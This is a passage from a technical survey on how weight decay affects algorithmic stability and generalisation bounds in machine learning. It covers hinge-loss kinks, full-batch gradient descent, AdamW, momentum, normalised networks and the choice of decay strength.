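
where c now depends on the step size. The constant v is of order dβ̄ + L̄², where d is the dimension of the data and the bars mark average smoothness and gradient constants. This has the same form as Theorem 3.12 of Hardt and colleagues, so the bound still grows with training time despite the decay. Small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have d = 3,072, so unless c is very small the growth is nearly linear.

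They also study a modified procedure that adds Gaussian noise to approximate the random variation of the gradients, which is large in diffusion models. With the added noise, the training dynamics contract and the stability bound stops growing with the number of steps. The result supports the idea that noisy gradients can help decay stabilise training, but it applies to the modified procedure, not to plain SGD.

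### Bounded weights without twin runs

Small decay can also help prove results without comparing two runs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) studies full-batch gradient descent with weight decay for a broad class of networks and squared error. The paper proves that the penalised training loss falls and that the weights enter a neighbourhood of the global minimisers of the unpenalised training loss.

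Part of the proof keeps the weights inside a ball, but its radius depends on the starting weights and starting loss instead of a global gradient bound. It uses another condition called dissipativity:

⟨∇R_S(w), w⟩ ≥ −ρ‖∇R_S(w)‖²,

where R_S is the average training loss without the penalty. The inequality has to hold in the ball wherever the gradient is not already very small. It limits how strongly a gradient step can push the weights away from the origin, but it places no limit on the distance between twin runs. The theorem requires λ < 1/(2ρ), so it needs decay to be weak enough, whereas contraction needs it to be strong enough.

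Wang and colleagues then split the error on new data into three parts. The data error depends on label noise and on how well the training inputs cover the input space. The optimisation error depends on how well the network fits the training set. The prediction variation error measures how much the learned function oscillates between nearby inputs.

This split offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In their account, the optimisation error becomes small before the prediction variation decays. The variation can then fall too if the weights stay near the global minimisers for long enough and the network's output scales approximately like a power of its weights. Longer training can therefore reduce the error on new data, whereas the drift bounds in this section at best level off with time.

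## Non-smooth losses: decay and step size together

The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w,x⟩) is convex, but its gradient jumps from −yx to 0 where y⟨w,x⟩ reaches 1. Take a single weight with yx = 1, and put the twin runs at 0.999 and 1.001. A plain gradient step with α = 0.1 moves the first run to 1.099 and leaves the second where it is, so the distance grows from 0.002 to 0.098. This growth factor increases without limit as the runs start closer to the kink on opposite sides, so no finite expansion factor q exists. The smooth convex bound relied on q = 1 − αλ and therefore does not apply.

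Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output max(0, x)) also have kinks, but their loss is not convex, so the bounds below do not cover them. If their gradients are bounded, only the limit of 2L/λ from the ball argument still applies, because that argument needs neither smoothness nor convexity.

### A recursion for the squared distance

Again write d = u − v for two weight vectors and g for the difference between their gradients on the same example. Convexity guarantees ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ 0, with or without kinks. A gradient step therefore never pushes the runs directly apart, but it can overshoot or move them sideways. Since g is at most 2L long, for αλ ≤ 1

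‖(1 − αλ)d − αg‖² = (1 − αλ)²‖d‖² − 2α(1 − αλ)⟨g, d⟩ + α²‖g‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)²‖d‖² + 4α²L².

On a shared example, then,

δ²_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ)²δ_t² + 4α²L².

Even when both runs use the same data, each step can add 4α²L² to the squared distance between them. Without decay, the distance can grow to 2αL√T after T steps. With decay, the squared distance levels off at 4αL²/(λ(2 − αλ)). For small αλ, this is about 2αL²/λ, so the distance levels off near L√(2α/λ).

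The differing example adds at most another 4αLδ_t to the squared distance, with probability 1/n per step. If s is the root-mean-square drift, its ceiling satisfies approximately

s² = 2αL²/λ + (2L/(λn))s, and so s ≤ L√(2α/λ) + 2L/(λn).

The term 2L/(λn) is the upper bound for smooth convex losses. The kink term, L√(2α/λ), does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it. Larger batches do not reduce it either, because every example in a batch may have a kink between the two runs' weights.

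The step size no longer cancels. With L = 1, α = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and n = 50,000, the kink term is 20 and the other term is 0.08. To bring the kink term down to 0.1, α must be at most λ/200. The table shows the downside of such a small α for single-example steps.

| Decay coefficient λ | Largest α for a kink term of 0.1 | Memory 1/(αλ) in steps | Memory in passes | 2L/(λn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000025 | 800 million | 16,000 | 0.08 |
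| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 2 million | 40 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |

The memory is also roughly the time training needs to move from its starting point to the penalised minimum. Halving λ while holding the kink term fixed quadruples both.

For the hinge loss, rounding off the kink avoids the kink term. Replacing the corner with a quadratic curve over a width of 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.05. For inputs of length at most 1, the rounded loss has β = 10 and still has L = 1, so the smooth bound holds for step sizes up to almost 0.2. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the drift ceiling falls from about 20 to 0.08. The original hinge loss also changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so 0.08 bounds the gap measured with that loss too.

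Some losses are smoother than those with kinks but not fully smooth. Suppose the gradients at u and v differ by at most a constant times ‖u − v‖^a, where a = 0 allows kinks and a = 1 is smoothness. For training without decay, Lei and Ying show that the squared drift has an extra term of the order of the sum of α_t^(2/(1−a)). When a = 0, this is the sum of α_t², as above, but when a = 1/2 it is the sum of α_t⁴, which is far smaller for small steps. When a is at least 1/2, their bound on the error on new data is similar to the bound for smooth losses and takes a similar amount of computation to reach.

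### One datum that redirects the whole run

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proved the first stability bounds for SGD on losses with kinks. They assume no weight decay but keep the weights in a bounded set. For full-batch gradient descent, the drift is at most

4L(α√T + αT/n),

and they prove a lower bound of the same order. SGD with independent draws has the same upper bound on its average drift. The matching lower bound for SGD holds from the first full pass onwards. Before that, its √T part is smaller by a factor of T/n, because the runs may not yet have met the differing example.

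Their lower bound uses only two loss functions. Every example shared by the two datasets has the loss max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν), where ν is tiny. The remaining example has the same loss in the first dataset, but in the second it has a linear loss with a tiny slope that raises all the coordinates equally. Both runs start at zero, where the gradient on the first dataset is zero, so that run never moves.

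In the second dataset, the first step raises every coordinate slightly above ν. The gradient of the maximum then points along one coordinate, say w₁, so the next step lowers w₁ by about α. That leaves w₂ among the largest, so the following step lowers w₂, and so on. These steps are perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the weights are about α√T from the origin after T steps. With α = 0.1, a hundred steps move the weights a distance of about 1, however small the slope that caused the first step. Averaging the weights over the run does not change the order of this distance.

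The example also shows how much decay can help. With decay, each coordinate's displacement shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at every later step, so the squared displacements add up to about α/(2λ). The distance settles near √(α/(2λ)), which is half the kink term for L = 1. The recursion therefore overestimates the worst-case distance by at most a factor of two, if the space has enough dimensions for the run to keep reaching new coordinates.

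The usual step size for one pass over the data is of order 1/√n. With T = n, α√T then stays of order 1 however large n is, so the stability bound is useless. Bassily and colleagues fix this by taking many more, much smaller steps, with α of order n^(−3/2) and T = n². For n = 10,000, this is 100 million steps of size 0.000001, and both α√T and αT/n fall to 0.01. They use the same schedule for differentially private training, where it gives the best possible order of error on new data.

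The construction depends on both runs starting exactly at the origin. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random start would keep the runs away from the region where the gradients jump, and they leave finding a lower bound that holds for random starts as an open problem. The two runs also end with almost the same loss, so the instability in this example does not harm predictions.

### Full-batch descent with weight decay

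Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, show that this instability can cause overfitting and test whether weight decay prevents it. They measure excess error, which is the population risk of the trained model minus the lowest population risk of any weight vector in the unit ball. They run full-batch gradient descent on the penalised training loss, with step size 2/(λ(t + 1)) at step t, and project the weights back into the ball after each step. The final model is an average of the iterates that gives more weight to later ones.

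For convex losses with bounded gradients, known results limit the expected excess error to the order of

1/(λ√T) + 1/(λn) + λ.

Amir and colleagues construct a problem on which it is at least of the order of

1/(λ√T) + λ,

up to a constant cap. The term λ is the price of pulling the weights towards the origin, and 1/(λn) comes from the differing example.

The term 1/(λ√T) comes from evaluating the kink term, L√(2α/λ), at the smallest step size that still lets training finish. A run with a fixed step size needs about 1/(αλ) steps to get near the penalised minimum, so with T steps α must be at least about 1/(λT). At α = 1/(λT), the kink term is √2·L/(λ√T). Amir and colleagues remark that a fixed step size of this order can be analysed in a similar way. Applying the squared recursion to their decreasing step sizes gives almost the same result, about 2.3L/(λ√T).

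Suppose the target excess error is θ. (The papers write ε, which here stands for stability.) The λ term requires λ to be at most of order θ, so 1/(λ√T) falls to θ only after about 1/θ⁴ steps. For θ = 0.01, that is 100 million steps, ignoring constants. About 10,000 examples are enough for this accuracy, so full-batch gradient descent computes 10¹² single-example gradients, while one pass of SGD reaches the same error with 10,000. Gradient descent without decay also needs about 1/θ⁴ steps when its step size is well chosen, so decay does not improve the rate.

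This result limits how far the stability of the exact minimiser carries over to training. If the penalised training loss is within Δ of its minimum, strong convexity guarantees only that the weights are within √(2Δ/λ) of the minimiser. With λ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.0001, that distance can be as large as 0.14. In the problem of Amir and colleagues, an excess error of θ requires a training accuracy of order θ². Their bound with decay improves as training continues, whereas the bound without decay contains the term αT/n and so eventually gets worse.

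The construction extends the example with two functions. Each training example is a random string of d zeros and ones, and weight on coordinate k adds to the loss only if the string has a 1 there, as half of all new examples do. If d is large enough, some coordinates are 0 in all n training strings, so moving along them doesn't incur this loss during training. A tiny linear term raises the weights on exactly those coordinates, and the kink then makes gradient descent move along them one after another. The run ends about 1/(λ√T) from the origin, with a population loss of the same order.

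A given coordinate is 0 in all n strings with probability 2^(−n), and the trap needs about one such coordinate per step. The theorem therefore assumes d ≥ T·n·2^(n+5). For n = 100 examples and T = 10,000 steps, which correspond to θ = 0.1, this requires at least about 4 × 10³⁷ weights.

Later work showed that, for training without decay, the lower bound does not require an enormous dimension. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, obtains the α√T bound for plain gradient descent in a dimension of order n + T^(1/3). Modern networks easily exceed this dimension, although their losses are not convex.

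Other forms of regularisation do not remove the need for 1/θ⁴ steps. In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021) extend this requirement to every method that uses the data only through full-batch gradients, including those with momentum, added noise, adaptive step sizes or any penalty that does not depend on the data. Their proof again needs a dimension that grows exponentially with n.

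Training to the exact minimum can also generalise poorly if the curvature is too weak. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem in only 6n dimensions whose loss is λ-strongly convex with λ = n^(−3/2). The training loss has a single minimiser, and with probability at least one half, its excess error does not shrink with n. For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), they prove a lower bound of order 1/(λn^(3/2)), compared with the known upper bound of order 1/(λn). With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.001, these are 0.001 and 0.1, so the worst case is still uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

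### Low error without stability

One pass of SGD does well on all these problems, and the proof never compares twin runs. Let w* be the best weight vector in the unit ball, and start at the origin. A step changes the squared distance to w* by at most

−2α⟨∇f(w_t; z_t), w_t − w*⟩ + α²L².

During the first pass, w_t does not depend on z_t, so the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. By convexity, the inner product is on average at least the current excess error. Summing over n steps bounds the average excess error by 1/(2αn) + αL²/2. With L = 1 and α = 1/√n, this is 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. At the same step size, the drift in the example of Bassily and colleagues is of constant order, so an unstable procedure can have a small error on new data.

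A small excess error does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a convex problem in which one-pass SGD has an excess error of order 1/√n, but its training loss exceeds its population loss by a constant. Since the expected gap equals the average effect of swapping one example, SGD does not satisfy even the weakest form of stability on this problem.

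Uniform stability is sufficient for a small gap, but SGD with n independent draws from the dataset is a clearer counterexample to the claim that it is necessary. This method is not uniformly stable on losses with kinks, yet Koren and colleagues show that, with a suitable average of the weights, its excess error and gap are both of order 1/√n.

Weight decay does not remove the large gap of one-pass SGD. When Koren and colleagues add the penalty to their problem and use step sizes 1/(λt), the gap is still at least of order 1/(λ√n), which is the kink term for T = n. Reducing it to 1/√n would require λ of order 1, which would worsen the population error that made one-pass SGD attractive. This construction also needs a dimension exponential in n.

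In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni prove that the worst-case excess error of SGD without decay is of order 1/(αT) + α√T from the end of the second pass onwards. With the best step size for one pass, a single extra pass can raise the error from order 1/√n to a constant. The worst-case example has dimension only about 500 times n. During the second pass the weights already depend on the examples, so the argument for fresh data fails, and the pessimistic stability bound gives the right order.

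These are worst cases over all convex losses with bounded gradients, and a linear classifier with hinge loss generalizes much better. As Vansover-Hager and colleagues note, when the weights of a linear model have limited length, training and population risk are close for every weight vector at once, so the gap is small whichever one training selects. A kink term of 20 for such a classifier reflects the limits of the drift argument and does not indicate overfitting.

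## AdamW, momentum and normalised networks

The bounds so far assume plain SGD and fixed constants L and β. Most large networks meet neither condition, because their optimisers average and rescale the gradients and their normalisation layers make L and β depend on the size of the weights.

### Adam with a penalty and Adam with decay

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradients and v for their squares, and subtracts αm/√v from the weight at each step. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones therefore move by similar amounts. Each update of the averages retains a fraction β₁ of the old m and β₂ of the old v, usually 0.9 and 0.999. These fractions are unrelated to the smoothness constant β.

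With an ℓ2 penalty, λw joins the gradient before Adam divides by √v, so a weight shrinks by a fraction of about αλ/√v per step. If √v is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for another, the first shrinks a hundred times as fast. AdamW, which *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* introduced, shrinks both at the same rate:

w ← (1 − αλ)w − αm/√v.

No L2 penalty coefficient makes Adam take the same steps as AdamW unless √v, the term Adam divides each weight's step by, is equal for all weights. "Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" reports a test error on image classification about 15 per cent lower in relative terms with AdamW than with Adam and an L2 penalty.

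Suppose that √v is a fixed number s_j for each weight j and that there is no momentum. AdamW then takes rescaled gradient steps on f + (λ/2) Σ s_j w_j² (Proposition 3 of the same paper, where the printed formula has an extra factor of 1/α). For a convex loss, this objective has curvature of at least λs_min, where s_min is the smallest s_j. Replacing one example therefore moves its minimiser by at most 2L/(λs_min n), compared with 2L/(λn) for the ordinary penalty. If s_min is 0.01, AdamW needs λ = 0.05 to get the stability guarantee that the penalty gives at λ = 0.0005. In return, old differences shrink at a rate of at least αλ in every direction under AdamW, while under the penalty that rate depends on the size of the gradients.

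### A second distance to track

In real training, v depends on the data. When one run draws the differing example, its v changes, and from then on the two runs take steps of different sizes even on shared examples. A recursion for the drift alone can't account for this difference.

Nguyen, Reddi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods*, therefore also track σ_t, the distance between the two runs' values of v. They set β₁ = 0, which removes momentum, and assume that no coordinate of √v ever falls below some positive number s. Leaving out factors of 1 − 1/n, and reading both distances as averages, their recursion for AdamW is

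δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − α(λ − U)) δ_t + αV σ_t + 2αL/(sn),

σ_{t+1} ≤ β₂ σ_t + (1 − β₂)(2Lβ δ_t + 2L²/n),

with U = (β/s)(1 + (1 − β₂)L²/s²) and V = β₂L/(2s³). (Their Theorem 5 prints βL in place of L² in U, but the proof gives L².) U plays the part that β played for SGD, enlarged because Adam divides the gradients by √v. V measures how much a difference in v changes the size of a step.

To keep the pair of distances from growing, Nguyen and colleagues require the squares of the four coefficients of δ_t and σ_t to add up to less than 1. This leads to two limits on the decay:

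λ > U + (1 − √(1 − α²V² − 4(1 − β₂)²L²β² − β₂²))/α, and λ < U + 1/α.

The first limit resembles the threshold λ > β for SGD, but its second term is very large. At β₂ = 0.999 the square root is at most 0.045, so αλ must exceed 0.955, and each step would have to erase more than 95 per cent of every weight. The upper limit is slightly too high because the recursion requires αλ ≤ 1, so the permitted range for αλ is at most 0.955 to 1.

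Adding up squares is a much stricter test than the recursion needs. If the distances settle, the second line gives σ = 2Lβδ + 2L²/n. Substituting this into the first shows that for αλ ≤ 1 they settle whenever λ exceeds

λ* = (β/s)(1 + L²/s²),

and the ceiling on the average drift is then

(2L/(sn)) (1 + β₂L²/(2s²)) / (λ − λ*).

β₂ has dropped out of the threshold, and α out of both expressions. AdamW on a smooth non-convex loss thus behaves like SGD with β replaced by λ*.

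That condition is still hard to meet. With β = L = 1 and s = 0.1, λ* is 1,010, so α would have to be below 0.001. The assumption about s can also easily fail. A hidden unit that is inactive on every example gets zero gradients, so v for its weights decays towards zero, leaving only Adam's small constant in the denominator. If the denominator is then 0.0001, λ* is about 10¹².

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the twin experiment. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 31 points in the plane, either to tell three clusters apart or to predict a noisy quadratic function, and repeated each comparison 20 times. The decay coefficient was 5.0 for classification and 1.0 for regression, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999. In both tasks, AdamW kept the twin runs closer together than Adam did and gave a smaller difference between training and test loss.

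With the step sizes listed for Adam, αλ was 0.0005 and 0.001, so the experiments were about a thousand times or more below the range the theorem covers. The experiments are evidence that decay can reduce drift in a small non-convex network, but they don't test the theorem's condition. Strong decay also shrinks the weights, which lowers the raw distance between two runs even if their predictions differ as much as before. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues varied only β₂.

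Larger values of β₂ gave smaller drift in all these tests. Their bound for Adam without decay contains a factor that grows exponentially with (1 − β₂)T, even for step sizes c/t, but this factor comes from the way they combine the two distances, so it doesn't explain the smaller drift. If we instead track the larger of δ and σ/(2Lβ), it grows by a factor of at most 1 + cλ*/t per step, which gives a bound polynomial in T for any fixed β₂.

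### Bounded weights and usable decay values

AdamW's weight decay keeps the weights bounded even if the gradients are not, because dividing by √v limits the size of each step. If |m|/√v never exceeds C, every weight ends up between −C/λ and C/λ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C = 1 when β₁ = β₂, and about 7.3 at the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

This bound is even less useful for stability than the corresponding ball for SGD, because it applies to each weight separately. Two networks with d weights can be 2C√d/λ apart. For a small GPT-2 with 124 million weights and λ = 0.05, that distance is more than 400,000 even with C = 1.

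Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, prove that every weight stays below 1/λ while the average gradient shrinks at a rate comparable to SGD's. But their theorem's settings imply αλT ≤ 1/20, so decay removes at most about 5 per cent of a weight over the whole run. The weights stay below the limit mainly because the steps are too small to reach it. Their measurements are more informative about ordinary training. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and in GPT-2, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1, the largest weight stayed below 1/λ throughout.

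They also show that too much decay stops AdamW from reaching a minimum well inside the limit. On the loss (x − 5)²/200 with noisy gradients, runs with λ at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 do not converge to 5, although 1/λ is at least 10. Noise keeps √v large, which weakens the pull towards the minimum but not the decay. Setting the two equal gives resting points of about 0.25, 2.2 and 4.8 respectively.

How much weight decay an optimiser tolerates depends on whether the decay term is divided by √v. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, study a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images, each with one patch that carries the label and one patch of noise. Adam changes each weight by about α, in a direction set by the sign of the total gradient (loss plus penalty). If the penalty's gradient λw is larger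 than the loss gradient, it determines that sign, and the network never leaves its starting point. AdamW applies decay separately from a step of size about α, so decay dominates only when λ|w| is around 1.

The usable range of λ for Adam therefore ends at a small value that depends on the initial weights, while for AdamW it extends to order 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with VGG16 and ResNet18 at a batch size of 16, Adam's test error rose sharply once λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW remained usable at values up to 0.5.

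A usable decay value does not always make training stable. Tang and colleagues prove that when the batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset, AdamW with λ of order 1 fits all the training images but has a test error of almost one half. Measured by classification errors, ε is therefore at least about one half. The network fits the noise patches early, before decay has much effect, and decay then preserves that fit. With small batches, the same network has a test error near zero.

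### Momentum

Momentum on its own also makes the update depend on more than the current weights. In its standard form, due to Polyak, training keeps a running sum of gradients and moves along it:

m ← μm + ∇f(w; z), w ← w − αm.

With momentum parameter μ, usually 0.9, a single gradient moves the weights by α times its length at first and by α/(1 − μ) times its length in total.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* covers non-negative, convex, β-smooth losses and every μ from 0 up to 1, without a gradient bound. It bounds the average squared drift that Lei and Ying use. For α ≤ (1 − μ)²/(β(1 + μ)(3 − μ)), that average is at most

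( 2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ)³ + T/((1 − μ)²n) ) · (8eβα²/n) Σ E R_S[w_t],

where the sum runs over the training losses at all steps. The paper has a similar bound for Nesterov's version of momentum.

Momentum worsens the drift bound by a factor of up to (1 + μ)/(1 − μ)^(3/2) compared with SGD at the same α, or about 60 at μ = 0.9. A factor of 10 comes from the larger total movement of the weights. SGD with step size α/(1 − μ) moves the weights equally far, and the momentum bound is worse than its bound only in the first term, which is 72 instead of 2. After several hundred passes over the data, the term T/n dominates and the two bounds nearly agree. However, the step-size condition is strict, allowing α only up to 0.0025/β at μ = 0.9.

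The theorem does not directly cover weight decay. It can be applied to the penalised loss, which is still non-negative, convex and smooth, but the resulting bound grows with T and does not improve with λ. The paper says that its results extend readily to strongly convex losses, but it does not state a bound. An earlier bound by Ramezani-Kebrya and co-authors covers strong convexity, but when the strong convexity comes from decay, it requires μ to be less than about αλ/3. For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this limit is about 0.000017.

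The linear loss −Lzw at least shows what to expect. If training adds decay to the loss as a penalty, momentum multiplies both the decay term and the effect of the differing example by 1/(1 − μ). The two factors cancel, so the mean difference between the runs still settles at 2L/(λn). The memory shortens from 1/(αλ) steps to about (1 − μ)/(αλ), or from 20,000 to 2,000 with the values above and μ = 0.9. If training applies decay directly to the weights, momentum amplifies only the effect of the differing example, and the mean difference settles at 2L/((1 − μ)λn), which is ten times as high for μ = 0.9.

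This calculation does not give such a ceiling for convex losses with curvature, because momentum can overshoot. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of Nesterov's full-batch method worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Their construction does not contradict the bound above, because that bound concerns random examples and an average over datasets, and because μ stays fixed.

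### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so for these weights

f(cw) = f(w) for every c > 0.

Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ⟨∇f(w), w⟩ = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w, once and then again, gives

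∇f(cw) = ∇f(w)/c and ∇²f(cw) = ∇²f(w)/c².

If the gradient has length G and the curvature is at most K for weight vectors of length 1, then at length r the gradient has length G/r and the curvature is at most K/r². Both grow without limit near the origin, so the loss has no global L or β, and every theorem that assumes them needs a lower limit on the length of the weights. Weight decay shortens the weights and so increases both the gradient and the curvature.

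A perpendicular gradient step always lengthens the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem,

r²_{t+1} = (1 − αλ)² r_t² + α²G²/r_t².

For small αλ, decay lowers r² by about 2αλr², and the gradient raises it by α²G²/r². The two balance at r⁴ = αG²/(2λ). The angle through which one step turns the weights is then about

αG/r² = √(2αλ).

G cancels out. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) and *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) both obtain this value. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) extend the result to other optimisers by assuming that noise dominates the gradients, and find that the predictions fit real networks well.

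| Optimiser | Angle per step | At αλ = 0.00005, in radians |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | √(2αλ) | 0.010 |
| SGD with momentum μ = 0.9 | √(2αλ/(1 + μ)) | 0.007 |
| AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 | √(2αλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) | 0.002 |

With momentum, successive steps point in similar directions, so the long-run movement is larger than these single steps suggest. For Adam with a penalty, the angle also depends on the size of the gradients, so different neurons turn at different speeds. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to neurons turning at equal speeds. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives the equilibrium length and angle for a general class of optimisers with decoupled decay, including a correction for momentum.

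For twin runs this changes what decay does. The Euclidean drift no longer measures how different the two networks are, since w and 2w compute the same function. What matters is the angle between the runs. Write u for the direction w/r, and g for the gradient at u. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, show that each step replaces u by

u − Φg, rescaled to length 1, with Φ = α/((1 − αλ)r²).

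The factor 1 − αλ, which reduced the distance between the runs in every earlier recursion, cancels in the rescaling. Weight decay now acts only through the effective step size Φ, which it increases.

Each draw of the differing example turns the two runs apart by an angle of at most about 2GΦ, so larger effective steps Φ allow more separation. Without decay, r keeps growing and Φ falls roughly like 1/(G√(2t)), so normalisation alone shrinks the effective steps over time. With decay, Φ levels off at about √(2αλ)/G. Over ten passes through 50,000 examples, one at a time, these bounds add up on average to about 0.04 radians without decay and 0.2 radians with αλ = 0.00005. These sums leave out the steps on shared examples, each of which can stretch a small angle by a factor of up to about 1 + ΦK. Stronger decay therefore also raises the worst-case growth.

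Stronger decay cannot restore the old contraction in Euclidean distance either, because λ would have to exceed the curvature K/r². The slope of the loss averages to zero around any full circle of directions, so it is zero somewhere within half a turn of every point. Since the slope changes by at most K per radian, G is at most πK. Substituting this bound into the equilibrium length shows that λ exceeds K/r² only if αλ is at least about 0.18, thousands of times the usual value.

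None of this proves that decay makes normalised networks generalise worse. The larger effective steps may lead training to better solutions, as D'Angelo and colleagues argue. The result also applies only to weights in front of a normalisation layer, which usually excludes the last layer and the normalisation layer's own scale parameters.

### Stable training and stable algorithms

Practitioners often say that weight decay stabilises training, usually meaning that the loss of a single run neither diverges nor oscillates badly. Algorithmic stability instead compares twin runs, and neither property implies the other. If the loss does not depend on the data, twin runs coincide even when the step size is so large that both diverge. In the two-valley example with weak decay, each run converges smoothly to a minimum, but the two end up 3.46 apart for any n.

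People confuse the stability of a single run with algorithmic stability partly because both depend on the same multiplier, 1 − α(h + λ), on a quadratic loss. A single run is stable if the multiplier stays above −1 at the highest curvature of the average loss. That curvature must therefore be below 2/α − λ, the threshold in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). For twin runs on a non-convex loss, the multiplier must also stay below 1 at the most negative curvature of each example's loss.

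The same paper finds that weight decay also shifts the threshold for AdamW. If v stays fixed, the threshold for the curvature after Adam's rescaling is (2/α − λ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). With α = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, decay lowers the threshold by about 2, from 38,000.

In real networks, decay shifts this threshold, and Saether and colleagues found that it also slows the rise in sharpness early in training. Their fully connected and convolutional networks both took longer to reach the oscillating phase as λ increased.

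To explain why the sharpness of their fully connected networks levelled off so far below the threshold, they compare two rates. Ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness at a rate p. Weight decay moves the weights towards the origin, which lowers the sharpness at a rate λ⟨∇S, w⟩, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Once the second rate exceeds p by a small margin, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches the usual threshold. This happened in the fully connected networks above a critical λ, but it did not happen in the convolutional networks while the sharpness was rising.

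Saether and colleagues also measured something closer to algorithmic stability, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. This kernel describes how a small gradient step on some examples changes the network's outputs on others. The eigenvalue fell steadily as λ increased, so a step on a swapped example should disturb the other predictions less. They did not train twin runs to check this, and all their experiments used full batches.

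Weight decay can destabilise the training of normalised networks. As a full-batch run approaches a minimum, its gradients vanish and nothing offsets the shrinking of the weights, so the effective step size Φ grows until the steps overshoot. Amin and colleagues solve this exactly for a normalised linear regression with a constant step size. The point where growth and shrinkage of the weights balance is unstable, and small deviations from it grow by a factor of √(1 + αλ(1 − αλ)) per step. These deviations double in about 28,000 steps at αλ = 0.00005, and in about 58 steps at αλ = 0.025, the highest value in the paper's main network experiments.

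Here the two kinds of instability coincide, because the differing example also causes a small deviation, which grows at the same rate. A falling step size prevents the growth. Amin and colleagues summarise the schedule in a number B, the factor by which Φ would change in one step if the gradient were zero:

B = (α_{t+1}/α_t) / ((1 − α_tλ)(1 − α_{t+1}λ)).

On CIFAR-10 they chose step sizes that held B constant. Accuracy peaked at B = 1 and was more than 20 percentage points lower at B = 0.98 and B = 1.02. The step-size schedules make this peak less surprising. With B = 0.98, the step size shrinks by at least 2 per cent at every step, so training soon stops. B = 1.02 leads to a constant step size with αλ close to 0.01, so the weight decay is strong. With B = 1, the step size falls roughly like 1/(2λt), which is half the classical schedule for strongly convex losses.

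## Choosing the decay strength: stability against fit

A useful λ has to balance stability against fit. For a convex loss, the stability bound 2L²/(λn) keeps falling as λ grows. With λ = 1,000, L = 1 and n = 50,000, ε is at most 0.00000004, but the weights stay within 0.001 of zero. A logistic model with inputs of length at most 1 then gives every label a probability between 0.49975 and 0.50025, so it has learned almost nothing.

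### The best decay for a convex loss

Let w* be any fixed weight vector that does well on new data, and let B be its length. Stability bounds the population risk of the trained weights w_T by their training loss:

E R[w_T] ≤ E R_S[w_T] + ε.

Let Δ be the optimisation error, the average amount by which the penalised training loss of w_T exceeds its minimum. That minimum cannot exceed the penalised loss of w*, and the penalty on w_T is never negative, so

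E R_S[w_T] ≤ E R_S[w*] + (λ/2)B² + Δ.

Since w* does not depend on the training set, E R_S[w*] equals R[w*]. Putting the two inequalities together gives

E R[w_T] − R[w*] ≤ 2L²/(λn) + (λ/2)B² + Δ.

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at λ = 2L/(B√n), where each equals LB/√n and the total is 2LB/√n. The table uses n = 50,000 and L = B = 1.

| Decay coefficient λ | Stability term | Fit term | Sum |
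|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.00025 | 0.080 |
| 0.0089 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0089 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

A λ that is k times too large or too small multiplies the bound by (k + 1/k)/2. A factor of two therefore raises it by only 25 per cent, while a factor of ten makes it about five times as large. The common value 0.0005 is 18 times too small for these constants, but it would be the best choice if a good solution had length 18.

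Both terms can be pessimistic when the loss has curvature of its own. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, works out the cost in fit for the loss (a/2)(w − c)². Gradient descent with constant decay settles at ac/(a + λ) instead of c, which leaves the loss above its minimum by

(a/2)(λ/(a + λ))²c².

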